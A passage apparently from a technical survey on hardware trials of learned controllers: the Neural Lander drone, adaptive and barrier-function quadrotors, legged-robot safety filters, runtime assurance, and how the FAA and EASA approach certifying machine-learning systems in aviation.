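The docking manoeuvre, the power grid and the satellite monitor in the earlier sections were all simulated. In a hardware trial, the plant, the sensors and the computer's timing are real, so the trial can expose a false assumption as well as a bad controller.

### A drone that corrects for the ground effect

A drone close to the ground gets extra lift because the air from its rotors interacts with the surface. If its controller ignores this ground effect, the drone struggles to descend the last few centimetres. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict this extra force and subtracted the prediction from a conventional controller's commanded force.

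Let s be the velocity error plus Λ times the position error, where Λ is a positive gain. The loop then follows

m ds/dt = −Ks + ε

where m is the drone's mass, K is a second gain and ε is the part of the force that the network fails to predict. If ε never exceeds εₘ in magnitude, V = ½m‖s‖² falls whenever ‖s‖ is above εₘ/K. The position error therefore shrinks to at most εₘ/(KΛ). For illustration, take K = 3 newtons per metre per second and Λ = 2 per second. If the network's error stays below 0.3 newtons, about 2 percent of the weight of the 1.47 kg drone, the drone ends up within 5 centimetres of its target.

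The proof needs a Lipschitz bound because the ground effect depends on the motor speeds. The network's input therefore includes the motor command, but the controller needs the network's output to compute that command, so it gives the network the previous command instead. Suppose the drone needs a vertical force of 10 newtons and the network predicts extra lift of 0.2 times the command. With the drone's state held fixed, the successive commands are 10, 8, 8.4 and 8.32, and they settle at 8.33. If the network predicts 1.2 times the command, they are 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.88, and they diverge.

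The commands to the four motors converge if the network's Lipschitz constant times the norm of the matrix that converts forces into motor commands is below 1. To meet this condition, Shi and colleagues rescale every weight matrix during training so that the product of the weight matrices' norms equals a chosen limit. This product is the loosest of the Lipschitz bounds in this field, but it takes little enough computation to enforce throughout training.

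With the one-step lag included, the limit on ‖s‖ becomes εₘ/(λ − Lρ). Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the gain matrix K, L is the network's Lipschitz bound and ρ limits how fast the commands change. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The desired trajectory has bounded position, velocity and acceleration.
2. The command changes by at most ρ‖s‖ from one step to the next.
3. The network's error never exceeds εₘ over the range of states and commands in use.

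The first is under the engineer's control. The second is too strong as stated, because it requires the motor commands to stop changing whenever s is zero. Shi and colleagues support it by comparing update rates, which are about 10 per second for the position controller, over 100 for the attitude controller and over 5,000 for the motors. This comparison suggests only that the change in the commands settles below some small constant c. The theorem still holds in a slightly weaker form, with a limit of (εₘ + Lc)/λ on ‖s‖.

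The third assumption is the hardest to check. The training data came from 350 seconds of manual flight by an expert pilot and contained no descents faster than 1 metre per second. The Lipschitz limit kept the network's predictions smooth for faster descents, but smoothness does not bound the error. For example, a network that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but its error is the entire ground effect. Extending an error bound from a sample to a state at distance r adds (L + L*)r to the bound, where L and L* are Lipschitz bounds on the network and the true force. Nobody knows L* for turbulent air, and it must be large in the second experiment, where the drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a table.

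Shi and colleagues give no value for εₘ, so the theorem doesn't predict a figure in centimetres to compare with the flights. They could have estimated εₘ from test flights. They computed the training data by subtracting gravity and the modelled thrust from the mass times the measured acceleration. The same calculation during a test flight gives the true force, which can be compared with the network's prediction to find its error.

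Over ten trajectories that rose to 1 metre and then landed, the learned correction reduced the final height error from 13 centimetres to zero and the sideways drift by up to 90 percent. Near the table, it reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Without the Lipschitz limit, the controller could produce unexpected outputs that led to a crash, possibly because its commands diverged as in the example. Even ten independent flights without a crash would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of a crash is below about 26 percent.

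*Neural-Swarm2* (2020) applies the same Lipschitz limit to groups of drones whose airflows interact. Its stability analysis also assumes a bounded learning error.

### Drones that adapt in flight

The landing drone's network was fixed before the flight, but more recent trials have used networks that adapt during flight. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports a four-minute outdoor flight of a quadrotor with a maximum take-off weight of 8.7 kg. The controller is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The drone located itself without external cameras by combining satellite positioning with optical flow, lidar and a barometer.

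During the flight, the control loop ran 50 times per second, but commands reached the flight controller only about 20 times per second because the transformer needed so much computation. A drone moving at 5 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between commands at 50 per second and 25 centimetres at 20 per second. A Lyapunov proof that assumes the command changes continuously applies at neither rate without an extra argument about sampling.

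*Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a high-order control barrier function as the safety certificate for a 38-gram quadrotor, which must stay at least 1 metre horizontally from the centre of each obstacle. This kind of function is meant for inputs that affect the constrained quantity only indirectly, as braking affects position by changing speed. A network learns the difference between the real dynamics and the model, and the safety condition uses the network's prediction.

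The training data for such a network are noisy even in a laboratory. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position 120 times per second, but the state estimates still contained errors. Computing acceleration from two velocity estimates 1/120 of a second apart can turn errors of 1 centimetre per second in each into an error of 2.4 metres per second squared, about a quarter of gravitational acceleration. A safety margin that allows for this much error keeps the drone much further from the obstacle.

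The network trains on a rolling buffer of up to 7,200 samples, about one minute of flight. The drone's state barely changes from one sample to the next, so the samples are not independent and the 3/n rule does not apply.

*Neural Barriers* also describes an offline version, which trains on 150 seconds of flight under a conventional robust barrier controller and then on another 150 seconds under the learned controller. The second stage is useful because the learned controller takes the drone to states that the conventional one avoided, which the first recording may not cover.

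### Robots on legs

A four-legged robot has many more state variables than a drone and repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ground. To build a barrier for such a robot, *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a simple model of how it moves across the floor and treats everything else as a random disturbance. The resulting claim is that the robot stays in the safe set with a given probability.

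The test course was 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. The robot, a Unitree Go2, had to cross it at 1 metre per second without leaving the safe set at the sides. An external camera system tracked its position. The robot consistently left the safe set both without a filter and with an ordinary barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. As with the actuator error in the section on barrier functions, a disturbance that the filter doesn't account for can push the state past the limit.

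The probabilistic filter relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent random quantities strays far from its average. Suppose the robot is pushed sideways by up to 1 centimetre in a random direction at each of 100 steps. In the worst case the pushes add up to a metre, but the probability that they move the robot more than 30 centimetres to one particular side is at most about 1 percent. A filter that accepts this risk can leave a much smaller margin. However, a ramp pushes the robot the same way at every step, so the model must include the average push.

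With this filter, the robot succeeded in four of five runs. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is above about 34 percent. Five runs are enough to show an improvement over filters that consistently failed, but far too few to confirm a guaranteed probability such as 95 percent.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a harder manoeuvre, a jump across a 25-centimetre gap by the same type of robot. The state has 36 dimensions. Cutting each side of a 36-dimensional box in half gives about 69 billion pieces, and the method treats the robot as a black box, so the verifiers from the earlier sections cannot feasibly provide a proof. The main evidence is 1,000 simulated jumps for each filter, in which a second policy, trained to push the robot's body, applies forces of up to 30 newtons.

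The study compared three specifications for the filter. A filter that only avoids falls rarely completes the jump, because it doesn't require the robot to cross. A filter that also requires the robot to reach the far side often gets it there, but the robot may then fall on landing. The third specification adds that the robot must remain safe afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often than the other two. On the real robot, the third filter also produced a jump with a safe landing.

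Another approach is to use the barrier function only in training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), the reward and a filter both steer the policy away from obstacles while it learns, and the final policy can run without a filter. This is useful because noisy state estimates make filters hard to use on real robots. But without the filter, the proof of invariance no longer applies, and safety depends on what the policy has learned. The barrier in *CBF-RL* also assumes that the robot reaches its commanded velocity immediately, but a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop.

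### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, introduced in the section on barrier functions, hands control to a simple trusted backup when a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave a safe set. The safety argument therefore covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the learned controller.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. For example, a vehicle that approaches a wall at 0.5 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop. But if the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the learned controller could accelerate until the next check. The vehicle would then be 5.5 centimetres closer to the wall and moving at 0.6 metres per second, and would need another 18 centimetres to stop, so the monitor must switch to the backup when the wall is still 23.5 centimetres away.

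The industry standard for this arrangement is ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. Automatic takeover has been in service on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014, in a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls it up if it is about to hit the ground. In civil aviation, the *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes emergency systems that take control of a small aeroplane, choose a suitable airport and land there. Some FAA rules assume a pilot, so an applicant may have to show that other features of the design provide an equivalent level of safety.

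These systems have the same structure but replace a human pilot rather than a network. The backup is also easier to specify for an aeroplane approaching the ground than for a robot in mid-jump, which no simple controller can bring to a safe stop.

### Why learned controllers do not fit the existing rules

In conventional certification, engineers derive the requirements for each system from those for the aircraft, and the requirements for each piece of software from those for its system. They then show that every part of the software serves a requirement. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that this doesn't work for a trained model, because nobody can trace thousands of weights to a higher-level requirement. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write aviation standards, makes the same point in discussing ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard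 for machine learning.

The FAA expects its general regulations to be adequate for a network that stays fixed in service. These regulations require a system to perform its intended function and to keep the effects of failures acceptable. However, the FAA considers the existing detailed guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for such networks. There is no agreed way to show that a network complies.

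The roadmap, published in 2024, separates "learned" systems, which are fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. Engineers can examine a learned system before it enters service and again after each update. For a learning system, they would have to certify the learning process, which the roadmap describes as a research topic. The landing drone's network is a learned system, and the online version of *Neural Barriers* is a learning system.

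This problem already arises with small aeroplanes. The issues list of March 2026 calls adaptive autopilots "non-deterministic" and new to the fleet, and the FAA was still drafting a policy for them. An adaptive controller can be deterministic in the mathematical sense, because the same history of measurements always produces the same command. The difficulty for a regulator is that the controller's response to a given measurement depends on the whole history. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* (2026) listed no drafts.

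Until general methods exist, the FAA suggests that companies gain experience with aircraft functions whose failure would have minor consequences, on a scale that runs from no safety effect to catastrophic. It also recommends experimental aircraft and small drones for early projects. For each project, the FAA and the applicant settle the open questions in a document called an issue paper.

### The European approach

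The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance. EASA (2026) sorts applications into levels by the role of the human. A level 0 system processes information automatically, with no link to decisions. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention. A learned controller that steers an aircraft would presumably fall under level 2 or 3.

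EASA describes its 2024 concept paper, which covers levels 1 and 2, as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper's aircraft use cases include visual landing guidance, radio frequency suggestions and automatic taxiing. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that also address the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules of each branch of aviation.

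EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning, which is used to train many of the controllers in this field, to its guidance only in a draft of the next concept paper. The draft also added level 3 and was open for comment until 12 August.

| Date | Authority | Document | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | EASA | AI Roadmap 2.0 | plan |
| March 2024 | EASA | Concept paper, issue 2 | initial guidance for levels 1 and 2 |
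| 2024 | FAA | Roadmap for AI safety assurance | principles and plan |
| November 2025 | EASA | NPA 2025-07 | proposed specifications |
| March 2026 | FAA | Small aeroplane issues list | policy on adaptive autopilots in preparation |
| June 2026 | EASA | Concept paper, proposed issue 3 | draft, adds reinforcement learning and level 3 |

EASA reports that certification projects already apply its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. It says the systems involved support pilots, air traffic controllers and other users. A controller that stabilises an aircraft has a different task, and its wrong outputs act on the control surfaces before anyone can check them.

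### The place of formal proof

Neither the FAA's overview nor EASA's requires formal proof. The FAA's roadmap says that new assurance methods "may include" criteria for choosing suitable formal methods and testing tools. It also proposes extensive stress tests of the network, followed by tests of the whole system and the aircraft. EASA's summary of September 2026 lists verification, robustness tests, data management and monitoring in service, but does not mention formal proof. The summary is only four pages long, so the omission is weak evidence of what the agency would accept in a particular project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US national transportation library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

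A closed-loop certificate could still supply some of the evidence authorities ask for. EASA wants applicants to show that a system works safely within a declared operational domain. A certificate specifies part of such a domain exactly, as a set of starting states and a class of disturbances. It also connects the trained weights to a system-level requirement, such as staying within a safe set, even though nobody can trace individual weights to requirements. The applicant would still have to show that the plant model describes the aircraft and that the computer runs the controller as the proof assumes.

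An authority would also need a reason to trust the verifier. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool used by aviation companies may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an authority applied the same principle to verifiers, the proof checkers from the previous section could provide that verification.

Both authorities also expect monitoring after approval, and the assumptions of a certificate indicate what to monitor. For a drone like the one in *Neural Lander*, the computer could record the difference between predicted and measured forces on every flight and raise an alarm when it exceeds εₘ. An alarm would mean the proof no longer covers the flight, even if the drone is still landing well.
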